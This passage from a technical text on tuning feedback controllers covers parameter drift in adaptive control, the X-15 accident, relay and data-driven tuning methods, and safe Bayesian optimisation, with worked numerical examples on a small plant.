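If the actuator's output is limited, the deviation can oscillate instead of growing without bound. With a limit of 5 units, k = 5.2 and no noise, an initial deviation of 1 leads to swings between about −4 and 2, a self-sustaining oscillation called a limit cycle. The command is at its limit on most steps, and on those steps the actuator has no spare capacity to counter other disturbances.

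### The far end of the search range

Bayesian optimisation normally searches within a fixed range for each parameter. These limits stop it from sampling arbitrarily extreme settings, but if some settings within them make the system unstable, the search may try those settings early.

Suppose the engineer allows gains from 0 to 2.5 on the small plant, and trials at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 have returned their expected costs of 1.60, 1.11 and 1.46. The Gaussian process and the selection rule are the same as before. Each gain's score is its mean minus two standard deviations, and the next trial uses the gain with the lowest score.

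| Gain k | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Score | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 0.59 | 0.70 | unbounded |
| 1.0 | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| 1.8 | 1.60 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| 2.2 | 1.84 | 0.72 | 0.41 | unbounded |
| 2.5 | 1.95 | 0.87 | 0.21 | unbounded |

The next trial is at k = 2.5, where the deviation changes sign and grows by 40% a step. All three trials so far were safe, and the model correctly predicts that k = 1.0 is better on average. But a setting at the edge has data on only one side, so its uncertainty is larger than in the middle and its score is lower, and therefore better. The other edge, k = 0, also scores better than the middle.

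With many parameters, most of the search box is close to its boundary. With ten, 89% of the volume lies within a tenth of the range from at least one face, so random starting trials will include many settings with at least one parameter near its limit.

A runaway trial can also produce a cost in the thousands, which distorts a model scaled for costs around 2. Engineers often cap the recorded cost to protect the model, but the record then no longer shows how bad the trial was.

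### Gains that drift in a quiet plant

Adaptive control, an older approach, adjusts the gains continuously while the plant runs, without separate trials. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace it to the 1950s. The early "MIT rule" changed each parameter in proportion to the tracking error and the error's sensitivity to that parameter. Engineers soon found that it could become unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measured error. Later designs came with stability proofs that relied on assumptions about the form of the plant.

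A simple adaptive law for the small plant shows one way this can fail:

k(t+1) = k(t) + γ x(t)²

A large deviation raises the gain. Without noise, the deviation dies away and the gain stops changing, but with noise x² is almost never zero, so the gain keeps rising, a problem known as parameter drift. For γ = 0.001, the gain passes its best value, 1.01, after about 440 steps and reaches the stability limit, 2.1, after about 1,200. Near the best gain, the remaining deviations are almost pure noise and provide no evidence that the gain is too low, but the law still raises it.

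Vernade and colleagues explain that accurate parameter estimates usually require "persistent excitation", meaning that the plant moves enough, and in enough different ways, to reveal its parameters. A good controller keeps the plant steady, so regulating it can conflict with learning its parameters.

In the 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues published counterexamples that exposed a second weakness. They connected adaptive controllers whose stability proofs assumed a simple plant to a plant with additional fast dynamics. Either a fast sinusoidal command or a small persistent disturbance could change the gains until the loop became unstable. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, this work showed that neither gradient rules nor the later laws with stability proofs were robust to bounded disturbances and unmodelled dynamics.

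Unmodelled dynamics can make a well-tuned gain unstable. Suppose each command to the small plant takes effect one step late and the engineer doesn't know this. The range of stable gains shrinks from 0.1–2.1 to 0.1–1.0. The best gain without the delay, 1.01, is now unstable, so an adaptive law that finds it will destabilise the real plant.

Researchers responded either by requiring commands that kept the plant sufficiently excited or by changing the adaptive law. There were three common changes:

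- **Dead zone.** The law ignores small errors. If the law above ignores deviations below 3, the drift at k = 1.1 falls to about 3% of its former rate. Useful adaptation at k = 0.5 also slows, to about 12%, and occasional large noise still causes some drift.
- **Projection.** The law keeps each gain within an interval chosen in advance, such as 0.2 to 1.8. This works only if the whole interval is safe. With the unknown delay, it isn't.
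- **Leakage.** The law continually pulls each gain back towards a nominal value. Subtracting 2γ(k − 0.5) at every step makes the gain settle near 1.0. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 1.5, it settles near 1.27 instead.

Vernade and colleagues note that projection and leakage keep the parameters bounded but can leave errors that depend on unknown quantities. They also cite recent dead-zone designs that make regulation errors arbitrarily small even when the parameters are highly uncertain.

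Drift still occurs on modern hardware. Chee, Oveissi and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation*, flew a quadcopter with a fixed-gain autopilot and four adaptive ones, three of which had dead zones. All four adaptive autopilots followed the planned path better than the fixed-gain one. But in the one without a dead zone, the pitch-rate gains drifted and the aircraft developed rapid pitch oscillations between 20 and 50 seconds into the flight, a problem that position errors alone would not have revealed. All three dead zones suppressed the oscillations, and the simplest worked best.

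### The loss of an X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. One of the three built had an adaptive flight control system, and it broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the only one in aerospace to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

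NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that found the edge of its stable range by raising the gain until a small oscillation began. The system then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a set level. This worked well enough for the aircraft to make 65 flights with the system, and NASA considered it superior to the fixed-gain aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere.

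However, the oscillation was not a reliable signal. When the aircraft moved very little, slack in the mechanical controls could hide the oscillation, and the gain drifted too high. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the small signal used to adjust the gain, so the gain rose further. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the pitch axis was using all the available control. Pilots usually couldn't tell when the gain differed from its intended value.

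*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the accident, which began with a different fault. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system. The aircraft drifted off heading and, about three minutes later, entered a spin. It came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system entered a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

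Analysts agree that the control system contributed to the break-up but describe its role differently. NASA wrote in 1971 that saturation removed damping and effective control, so the motions left over from the spin continued until they exceeded the structural limits. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destructive loads directly to oscillations that the adaptive system caused. They add that Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle by disengaging the system when he switched to manual control, as the procedure required.

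The effects of the adaptive gains are harder to separate from those of other causes in the minutes before the spin. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance triggered the accident. They also criticise untested experimental equipment, a display whose single main instrument had two modes, and ground controllers who kept reassuring the pilot despite signs of malfunction. The original Air Force and NASA inquiry suggested that Adams might have been prone to spatial disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected his flying during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also describes electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions.

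In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the anomalous behaviour with a detailed simulation of the aircraft and its original controller. This supports the view that the system's design caused the failure, rather than a random malfunction. However, the accident was not a case of adaptive gains alone destroying a healthy aircraft.

### Changing between two stable settings

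A search can upset a plant without trying a single unstable setting, because the change itself can cause a disturbance. Suppose a constant load of 2 units pushes on the small plant, and the controller has an added integral term:

u = −k x − h z

Here z is the accumulated deviation. With k = 1.0 and h = 0.1, the plant settles at its target with z = 20, where the integral term cancels the load. If the algorithm changes h to 0.3 without changing z, the command jumps from −2 to −6. The deviation swings to −4.4 and takes about six steps to return to zero, although both settings are stable. Rescaling z to 6.7 at the same time would avoid the jump.

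Frequent switching between settings can make the plant unstable even when each setting is stable on its own. In the long run, deviations shrink by a factor of about 0.71 per step with k = 2.6 and h = 2.0, and by 0.89 with k = 0.6 and h = 0.3. But if the algorithm alternates between the two at every step, deviations grow by about 80% every two steps, because each setting leaves the plant in a state that the other initially amplifies. Holding each setting for 20 steps gives the deviations time to die away. Searches that keep one setting for a whole trial therefore have some protection that algorithms updating at every step lack.

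A bad trial can also distort the measurement of the next one. If a deviation of 1 grows for 50 steps at k = 0 and the search then switches to the incumbent, the incumbent's trial starts from a deviation of 117. Even with an actuator strong enough to bring the plant back, the incumbent's measured cost over 100 steps would be about 220 instead of its normal 1.60. Unless the plant settles before the next measurement begins, the search will assign the high cost to the wrong setting.

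### Learning on a moving vehicle

*L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes flight tests in which engineers deliberately reduced an aircraft's roll stability and let a self-learning controller adapt. The aircraft first went through its worst period, with large tracking errors and roll oscillations, which died down for a time once the controller had more accurate models.

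In *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026) tested a neural-network controller on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a line on the floor. They first trained the network to imitate human drivers, then let a reinforcement-learning algorithm change the network's weights at every time step as the car drove. A person watched and took over if the car strayed too far, which ended the lap.

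Most of the controllers got worse at first. The researchers attributed this to the critic, which started with random weights and so gave poor guidance early on. Over ten laps, most controllers improved beyond their starting performance, but the early decline would have been a serious problem in a full-sized vehicle.

The researchers also shifted the steering angle by 0.1 radians, about 19% of its range, to see whether the controller could adapt. In three tests, one of which also added disturbance from sunlight, the reward per lap changed as follows.

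| Test | Last lap before the shift | First full lap after | Best lap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1,901 | −4,854 | −1,708 |
| Steering | 2,418 | −2,376 | −1,064 |
| Steering and sunlight | 1,779 | −1,307 | −938 |

Even the best laps regained only 12% to 47% of the lost reward, and their rewards all stayed negative. These figures don't support Lemmel and colleagues' description of the recovery as reaching levels comparable to the initial rewards.

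A poor choice of hyperparameters, the settings of the learning algorithm, made the controller steadily worse. As long as results kept falling short of the critic's predictions, the controller chose from an ever wider range of actions. In simulation, this made the car brake more and drive more slowly until it stopped. The most sensitive hyperparameter was the learning rate of the part that chooses actions. Lemmel and colleagues tried values from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁷ in simulation and found that about 10⁻⁶ worked best. Repeating that search on a real plant would expose the plant to the bad values as well. They strongly discourage using the method in safety-critical applications, such as vehicles carrying people.

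### What to record during tuning

An average can hide a single disastrous trial. If 99 trials on the small plant cost 1.20 each and one costs 41, the average is still just below the incumbent's 1.60. The next table shows that cumulative cost has the same weakness. It compares two tuning runs of ten trials each, using expected costs, a per-trial cost limit of 3 and an actuator that can deliver up to 5 units.

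| Measure | Ten trials at k = 0.415 | Nine at k = 1.0, one at k = 2.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative cost relative to the incumbent | +3.15 | +3.15 |
| Worst trial | 1.92 | 9.17 |
| Number of violations | 0 | 1 |
| Depth of the violation | none | 6.17 above the limit |
| Commands beyond the actuator's range | almost none | about a third of the steps in the worst trial |

The two runs have the same cumulative cost, but the first plant was slightly sluggish throughout and the second came close to instability. An engineer needs all five measures to tell these runs apart. Recording the largest deviation within each trial, in physical units, is also useful because a short excursion can do damage without raising the trial's average cost much.

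Aborted trials need their own entry, with the reason and the time they ended. A lap that ends early has less time to accumulate penalties, so its total can look better than that of a bad but completed lap. Summary plots can also hide failures. Lemmel and colleagues plot the median reward per lap for the three controllers of each type they tested on the car, and a median of three stays the same no matter how badly the worst controller performs.

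Finally, the log should include the gains and the actuator's activity over time. On the quadcopter, these records showed the drift and the oscillation while the position error still looked good. On the X-15, recordings of the gains showed deviations from the intended value that the pilots usually couldn't feel.

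## Reducing the trials that must run on the plant

An engineer can often avoid most of the risky trials. The easiest way is to tune fewer controller parameters. The next options are methods that need only a few mild experiments, searches in a simulator, and a direct measurement of where the plant becomes unstable. A search on the plant can then start from a good setting, stay within known limits, and finish in tens of trials.

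### Keep the controller and tune few numbers

On an ideal bowl-shaped cost, an evolution strategy needs about 28 trials to cut the distance to the optimum tenfold for a PID controller with three gains, compared with about 3,200 for the traffic controller in Utah. Stenger and colleagues give another reason to keep a proven structure, which is that a PID controller already handles the plant's moment-to-moment behaviour, so the search only has to find the best fixed gains. They estimate that tens of experiments may then be enough, whereas deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions.

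The choice of numbers to tune also affects safety. Suppose an engineer has a correct model of the small plant. Instead of tuning the gain k directly, the engineer tunes the weight r on effort in the cost x² + r u² and calculates the best gain for each r. As r goes from zero to infinity, the calculated gain falls from 1.10 to 0.19. All of these gains are stable, so the search can't destabilise the plant. This protection depends on the model being correct. If the plant has a one-step delay that the model leaves out, any r below about 0.11 gives a gain above the true stability limit of 1.0.

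The scaling of the tuned parameters also matters. Martínez-Jiménez, Miller-Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Tune with Biased Gradients*, tuned the controllers of electronic throttle valves, which regulate the air supply of car engines. Their controller has two coefficients, initially 10 and −8, and the strength of its integral action depends on their sum, so lowering both by 1 removes the integral action. The researchers therefore tuned the logarithms of two other quantities, which kept those quantities positive and made each step a percentage change.

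### Relay auto-tuning

The Ziegler–Nichols method raises the gain until the output oscillates permanently. Simple rules then convert this ultimate gain and the oscillation's period into controller settings. For a purely proportional controller, the setting is half the ultimate gain. On the small plant this gives a gain of 1.05, whose expected cost is within 0.3% of the minimum. With the hidden one-step delay, the ultimate gain drops to 1.0 and the rule gives 0.5, which is again almost the best possible. The rule still works with the delay because the experiment is run on the real plant. But the experiment also takes the plant to the edge of stability, and *Model-free practical PI-Lead control design by ultimate sensitivity principle* (2025) warns that the oscillation tends to grow if the gain rises any further.

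Relay auto-tuning gets similar information from an oscillation of limited size. According to Hang, Åström and Wang (2002), in *Relay Feedback Auto-tuning of Process Controllers*, industry had already used it successfully for more than 15 years. A typical test has five steps:

1. Bring the plant to a steady state near its target.
2. Measure the noise for a few seconds and set a band around the target that is wider than the noise.
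3. Replace the controller with a relay, which switches the command between two values each time the output leaves the band. On most industrial processes, this produces a steady oscillation.
4. Measure the oscillation's amplitude a and its period. If the relay moves the command by h either side of its middle value, the ultimate gain is approximately 4h/(πa).
5. Calculate the controller settings from a tuning rule.

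In an example from *Simulation work on Fractional Order PIλ Control Strategy* (2014), h = 0.5 and a = 0.2 give an ultimate gain of 3.18. From this gain and a period of 2.4, the Ziegler–Nichols rule gives a proportional gain of 1.43 and an integral gain of 0.72.

Smaller relay steps disturb the plant less, and autotuning products differ greatly in the step size they use. Berner, Soltesz and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Comparison of PID Autotuners*, tested two commercial autotuners and two of their own on laboratory tanks. The ABB product limits the relay to 10% of the control range by default. The Honeywell product swings the command between its minimum and maximum for two full cycles, which many plants in service could not tolerate.

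The quality of the result also varies. On one tank, the accumulated error after a disturbance was 145 with the ABB settings and 453 with Honeywell's. One of the researchers' own designs, which uses a test that stops after three relay switches, reduced the error to 51. Their other design had an error of 518 because it misidentified the type of process.

Relay tuning assumes that the plant has an ultimate gain, and *A Generalized Forced Oscillation Method for tuning Proportional Resonant Controllers* (2018) discusses modified tests for plants that have none. The plant must also tolerate losing its normal controller during the test. On the small plant, a relay that moves the command by 0.5 can correct only deviations smaller than 5, and noise may push the plant beyond that.

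### Iterative feedback tuning

A relay test gives controller settings through a rule of thumb that does not use the engineer's own cost function. Iterative feedback tuning follows the slope of that cost function, as a policy gradient does, but it measures the slope using only the current settings.

On the small plant, the engineer first runs a normal trial at k = 0.5 and records the deviation x₁. A slightly higher gain would have changed each command by a small multiple of −x₁, and the loop would have carried the effect forward. The second trial therefore keeps the gain at 0.5 and adds −x₁ to the command at each step. Apart from fresh noise, the new deviation x₂ shows how x would change with the gain. The slope of the cost is the average over the trial of

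2(1 + 0.1k²) x₁x₂ + 0.2k x₁²

This average has the correct expected value, −2.85. Its standard deviation from two 100-step trials is about 1.3. Two trials at gains of 0.3 and 0.7 give a standard deviation of 2.2 and also a systematic error.

The second trial disturbs the plant, raising its mean-square deviation to 4.3 times the usual value. Halving the added signal lowers this to 1.8 times and raises the standard deviation of the slope estimate only to 1.5. The saving in trials grows with the number of gains, because the same recordings give the slope for every gain. *Data-Driven Multi-Objective Controller Optimization for a Magnetically-Levitated Nanopositioning System* (2020) shows that some versions need a third trial to keep the estimate unbiased. Its proof assumes that the noise averages zero and is independent between trials.

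The method assumes that the plant is linear and starts both trials in the same state. Throttle valves violate both assumptions because friction makes them stick. A stuck valve can rest at the same angle under quite different controller commands, which adds an error to the slope. This error grows as the added signal gets smaller, so a gentler experiment can give a less accurate slope.

Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues measured the effect on digital twins, simulation models fitted to data from ten real valves. In the better half of the settings they examined, following the estimated slope reduced the cost only 69% of the time. Without friction, the figure rose to 93%. The tuning typically achieved half the possible improvement within 10 to 15 updates and then stalled. After 40 updates, 19% to 46% of runs had a higher cost than at the start.

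The method was then used to tune two real valves. On one, a step along the estimated slope made no detectable difference. On the other, the update rule Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, drifted to a controller worse than the original. An engineer using the method on a plant with friction should therefore stop early and compare the result with the original controller in repeated trials.

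### Virtual reference feedback tuning

Virtual reference feedback tuning can work from a single recording, possibly one that already exists. The engineer specifies how the plant should respond to a changing target, then calculates the target, called the virtual reference, that would have produced the recorded output if the plant had responded that way. Subtracting the recorded output from the virtual reference gives a virtual error, which a good controller should turn into the recorded commands. Choosing the controller gains that best reproduce those commands is usually a least-squares problem.

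Suppose the small plant should follow a target r according to x(t+1) = 0.1x(t) + r(t). The virtual reference is then x(t+1) − 0.1x(t), and the virtual error is x(t+1) − 1.1x(t), which equals u(t) + w(t). Without noise, the virtual error equals the command, so the fitted gain is 1.0, almost the best possible. But on a long recording of the incumbent with normal noise, plain least squares gives a gain of only 0.28, because it treats the noise as error that the controller did not respond to. A controller with that gain would have a cost of 3.1, nearly twice the incumbent's.

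*Advanced control based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) recommends instrumental variables for noisy data, which means weighting the fit with a signal that is related to the command but unrelated to the noise. The command itself works here because the incumbent sets it before the noise arrives. Dividing the sum of u² by the sum of u times the virtual error gives a gain of 1.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 from 100 steps. Gains within one standard deviation give a cost below 1.15, so the engineer gets most of the available improvement from an existing log.

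The example uses a target response that a single gain can achieve exactly. An engineer doesn't usually know such a response in advance, and *Virtual reference feedback tuning with robustness constraints* (2021) describes a filter that reduces the resulting error. Like adaptive control, the method needs persistent excitation. *VRFT with ARX controller model and constrained total least squares* (2020) notes that "no special experiment" is necessary if the recording already provides it. *Data-Driven Control Of Power Converters* (2025) applies the method to converters using a single experiment. The basic fit doesn't check stability, so the first trial of the new setting still needs supervision.

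### Searching in a simulator

A simulator can run thousands of trials without risk to the plant, but the setting that works best in simulation may work poorly on the plant. The hidden delay shows how badly a search can go wrong.

| Gain k | Expected cost without delay | Expected cost with delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.80 | 3.90 |
| 0.5 (incumbent) | 1.60 | 2.96 |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.99 |
| 1.01 | 1.11 | unbounded |

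A simulator that omits the delay would recommend 1.01, a setting that makes the real plant unstable. The engineer could detect this before running any new setting, because the incumbent's cost would be 2.96 in operation but 1.60 in the simulator, a gap of about four times the standard deviation of a 100-step trial. Engineers should therefore compare the simulator with the incumbent's records before starting any search.

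If the engineer can't tell which model is right, they can run a robust search for a setting that works in both. Minimising the larger of the two costs gives k = 0.51. This setting is safe with the delay, but without it the cost falls only from 1.60 to 1.57, so ruling out the delay would help far more than further searching.

Larger studies vary many features of the model at once. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (Mishra, Wu and Xu, 2026) varied the speed of a simulated robot joint along with its delays, noise and actuator limits. A stability formula and a short simulation rejected 11.6% of randomly chosen gains before the full evaluation. Tuning reduced the median tracking error from 0.687 to 0.470, but the study included no hardware tests. Its search scored each setting by the median across models, so a setting could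 fail badly in almost half of them without affecting its score. For a safety-critical plant, the worst few results matter more than the median. Some of the work that Stenger and colleagues review therefore searches for the model errors that do the most damage.

The throttle valves are a recent test of how well simulated results carry over to real hardware. On data not used for fitting, the digital twins' angle errors were between 4.9° and 13.9°, mostly because the real valves stuck in different places from one cycle to the next. The twins reproduced how friction misleads the tuning, but they did not predict which update rule would work best on each real valve. If the engineers had run the tuning on a twin first, they would have seen the drift but not learned how to avoid it.

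A search can also combine simulated and real trials, which is called multi-fidelity optimisation. A related method starts the Gaussian process from the simulated cost curve, so that real trials only have to correct it. If the simulator's noise variance is 20% too low, for example, every cost on the small plant comes out 20% too low but the best gain stays the same, and a few real trials at the incumbent would correct the curve. The missing delay also changes the curve's shape, and detecting that takes trials at more than one gain. Only three of the 110 hardware studies reviewed by Stenger and colleagues reported starting from anything other than a flat curve.

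Logged data can replace a simulator for some components. An engineer can test a new state estimator, which infers quantities that the sensors don't measure, by replaying old measurements through it. A new controller would have changed the measurements, so testing it requires a model or a method such as virtual reference tuning.

The logs also provide a starting point for the search without any new trials. After 100 past trials of the small plant, the engineer knows the incumbent's average cost to within about 0.03. A local search from the incumbent is less likely to reach unstable settings than a search of the whole range, but it may miss a better setting further away.

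### Measuring the stability limit first

When neither a model nor the logs show where instability begins, the engineer can approach the limit in small steps before starting the search. In *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020) did this on an industrial grinding machine. They tuned one gain in each of two nested controllers, an outer one for the position of a moving axis and an inner one for its speed.

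They started from the nominal settings and raised one gain at a time until vibration in the position error crossed a threshold. They then restricted the search to at most 75% of these critical gains. A penalty in the cost function discouraged settings near the upper end of that range, because the best setting without the penalty lay at the limit of the safe range, where the loads of actual grinding could have made it unsafe.

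| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Finding the critical gains | 26 |
| Initial data for the Gaussian process | 15 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 5 |
| Total | 46 |

The final setting performed more than 20% better than the nominal one, and one overshoot measure fell by half. More than half the experiments went into finding the limits, but the machine could run these experiments between production cycles. The nominal gains were conservative, so they left more room for improvement than well-tuned gains would have.

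In a scan of the small plant that starts at k = 0.6 and rises in steps of 0.1, the expected cost first exceeds 3 at k = 1.9. The 14 trials have a total cost of 22.4, the same as 14 trials at the incumbent, because the good settings along the way offset the bad ones at the end. A cap at 75% of 1.9 allows gains up to 1.43, a range that includes the best gain. With noisy trials, the scan could stop a step or two early or late.

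This scan only increases the gain, so it would miss the lower limit at 0.1. Khosravi and colleagues scanned each loop with the other gain fixed, and they acknowledge that this ignores how the gains affect each other. Wear or a change of load can move the limits, so an old scan may no longer be valid. The plant must also tolerate brief vibration, and the detector must stop the trial before the vibration does damage.

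In the same study's simulations, a relay test tuned three parameters with one experiment. Bayesian optimisation took 25 initial trials and about 71 more, but its final cost-function value was roughly half as high. The extra trials may be justified for a machine that repeats the same movement all day, but the relay result could be good enough for a plant where each trial is risky.

### What tens of trials can achieve

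Bayesian optimisation is now commonly used for the remaining search on hardware. The September 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues covers 110 hardware studies, the great majority of which tuned fewer than ten parameters. The applications ranged from wind farms to prosthetic legs, but 26 were laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and small drones.

The review also includes a small benchmark on a simulated cart-pole, a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. The controller had four parameters. Each method ran 20 searches, one per random seed, with 40 trials in each search.

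| Method | Median final cost | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation, expected improvement | 4310 | 48 |
| Bayesian optimisation, entropy search | 4321 | 165 |
| Bayesian optimisation, confidence bound | 4357 | 250 |
| Space-filling samples | 4647 | 190 |

The space-filling samples spread the trials evenly over the range without using the results of earlier trials. The best version of Bayesian optimisation beat them by a statistically significant margin of about 7%, but the three versions did not differ significantly from one another. The margin may be modest partly because of the search ranges, which the researchers had set in advance. The benchmark also scores only the final controller, so it doesn't measure how badly the cart-pole behaved during the 40 trials.

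It is still unclear whether Bayesian optimisation is the best method for tuning controllers on the plant. Stenger and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have rigorously compared it with other learning methods, including reinforcement learning that builds a model of the plant. They cite evidence that Bayesian optimisation needs fewer trials than CMA-ES and similar methods, but some less common search methods have matched it.

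When trials are noisy, the setting with the lowest measured cost may not be the best one. If an engineer ran the small plant's incumbent setting 40 times, the lowest measured cost would typically be about 1.0, which is below the best setting's true cost of 1.11. The review therefore recommends choosing the tested setting with the lowest cost predicted by the Gaussian process, which averages out some of the noise.

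Tuning only a few parameters also limits how far the search can lower the cost. Suppose a constant load of 2 units pushes on the small plant. A controller with only a proportional gain always leaves some deviation, and even its best gain, about 1.6, has a cost of 3.9. Adding an integral term can remove the constant deviation and bring the cost down to about 1.5. Most of the remaining excess comes from the effort of holding the load. If a careful search stops improving at an unsatisfactory cost, the engineer should reconsider the structure of the controller before running more trials.

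A short search can still be dangerous, as the jump to k = 2.5 on the small plant showed. Khosravi and colleagues used a constrained version of Bayesian optimisation that multiplies each setting's expected improvement by the predicted probability that it stays within the limit. A setting with a large expected improvement can therefore be chosen despite a substantial risk of violation. Their simulated runs of 50 trials had a median of one violation.

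## Searching only inside a set of settings believed safe

Before each trial, safe Bayesian optimisation identifies the settings that the results so far show to be safe, and it chooses only from those. The constrained search that Khosravi and colleagues used instead weighs a setting's risk against its expected improvement. The safe set starts small, often with the incumbent alone, and grows when trials near its edge give good results.

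Most work in this area builds on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to apply it to a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

The engineer supplies a grid of candidate settings, a limit J_max on the cost and at least one setting that already respects it. Each round then has six steps:

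1. Fit the Gaussian process to all trials so far. For every candidate θ, it gives a predicted mean μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ).
2. Form an optimistic and a pessimistic bound on the cost: l(θ) = μ(θ) − βσ(θ) and u(θ) = μ(θ) + βσ(θ).
3. Keep the candidates whose pessimistic bound meets the limit. These form the safe set, S = {θ : u(θ) ≤ J_max}.
4. Within S, find the possible optima, M = {θ in S : l(θ) ≤ the lowest u in S}. Every other safe setting is worse than the best one even on its optimistic bound.
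5. Within S, find the expanders, G. A setting is an expander if a trial there that returned its optimistic value l(θ) would bring at least one new candidate into S.
6. Run the setting in M or G with the widest interval, u(θ) − l(θ), and add the result to the data.

When the search ends, the engineer takes the setting in S with the lowest pessimistic bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues maximise a performance score, so their formulas are the mirror image of these. They used β = 2.

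Step 3 would have changed the earlier example of ordinary Bayesian optimisation, in which the search chose an unstable setting, k = 2.5, after three safe trials on the small plant. With a limit of 3 and β = 2, the pessimistic bound at k = 2.5 is 3.69, so SafeOpt would exclude it. It would also exclude k = 2.2 (3.28) and, narrowly, k = 0 (3.06). But the bounds are reliable only if the model is accurate. This model puts the edge of the safe set at about k = 2.04, and SafeOpt would run its next trial there, where the true cost is 12.

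SafeOpt originally applied the safety limit to the performance measure itself. Berkenkamp and colleagues reason that an unstable plant will usually score badly if the trial is long enough. For limits on other quantities, such as commands or the plant's state, they refer to a companion paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*.

### An expansion worked by hand

The original SafeOpt used a slope bound, an upper limit on how fast the cost can change with the setting. This version is easy to follow by hand if the trials have no noise. Suppose the limit on the small plant is J = 3 and the engineer knows that the cost never changes by more than 15 per unit of gain inside the safe region. A trial at gain k then certifies every gain within a distance of

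(3 − J(k)) / 15

The bound on how fast the cost can rise has to hold only inside the safe region, where the cost is below 3. If the cost at a safe gain is c, and it rises by at most 15 per unit of gain while it is below 3, it can't reach 3 until the gain has changed by at least (3 − c)/15.

The incumbent gain, k = 0.5, has a cost of 1.60, which is 1.40 below the limit. Gains within 0.093 of it, from 0.41 to 0.59, are therefore certified safe. The cost at either end of this range could be anywhere from 0.20 to 3.00, so the intervals are equally wide and the two ends tie as the first choice. If the search tries the upper end first, it continues as follows.

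| Trial | Gain k | Cost J(k) | Certified distance | Certified range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.093 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.39 | 0.107 | 0.41 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.117 | 0.41 to 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.16 | 0.123 | 0.41 to 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.126 | 0.41 to 1.07 |

The best gain, about 1.01, is now inside the range, and no trial has come near the limit. The steps grow as the cost falls, because a lower cost leaves more room below the limit. The total cost over the four trials was 4.92, compared with 6.41 for four trials at the incumbent, so the plant benefited even during tuning. Lowering the gain first would have been worse, since a trial at 0.41 has a cost of 1.96.

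The slope bound of 15 is correct here by a small margin. The cost stays at or below 3 for gains between about 0.29 and 1.84, and the slope is steepest at the lower end of that range, where it reaches 14.4.

Noise makes the safe range grow in smaller steps. Suppose each trial returns its expected cost, but the search adds a margin of two standard deviations for the noise of a 100-step trial. The search can then certify only gains within 0.05 of the incumbent, and the safe range takes six trials to include the best gain.

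### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the true values of the cost and the safety quantities stay between the bounds for all settings and trials simultaneously, with a probability that the engineer chooses in advance. It requires these quantities to be smooth enough for the chosen kernel and the noise to be well behaved.

*Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Widmer, Kang and colleagues, 2023) proves a typical guarantee for one of SafeOpt's successors. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, two things hold: no trial violates a limit at any moment, and after a finite number of trials the recommended setting is within ε of the best one that the search can reach safely. This probability covers the whole search, so the risk doesn't accumulate from trial to trial. With δ = 0.005, the chance of any violation is at most 1%.

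The second half of the guarantee is less useful in practice. The number of trials the theorem requires grows with the square of the number of candidate settings and with 1/ε². For a grid of 10,000 settings, the first factor alone is 100 million. Widmer and colleagues describe the theorem as a worst-case result, and real searches finish in far fewer trials, but an engineer can't use the theorem to plan how many trials to run.

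SafeOpt finds the best setting within the region that it can reach from its starting point by certified steps. If a better setting lies outside that region, SafeOpt will never find it, even though its guarantee still holds.

### Expanding only towards a better setting

SafeOpt runs trials to enlarge the safe set whether or not the new settings are likely to perform well. On the small plant, it would continue past the best gain. Bringing both ends of the certified range within 0.01 of the true limits would take twelve more trials, nine upwards and three downwards. Their average cost would be 1.89, worse than the incumbent's, and the best of them would improve on the trial at 0.94 by only 0.002.

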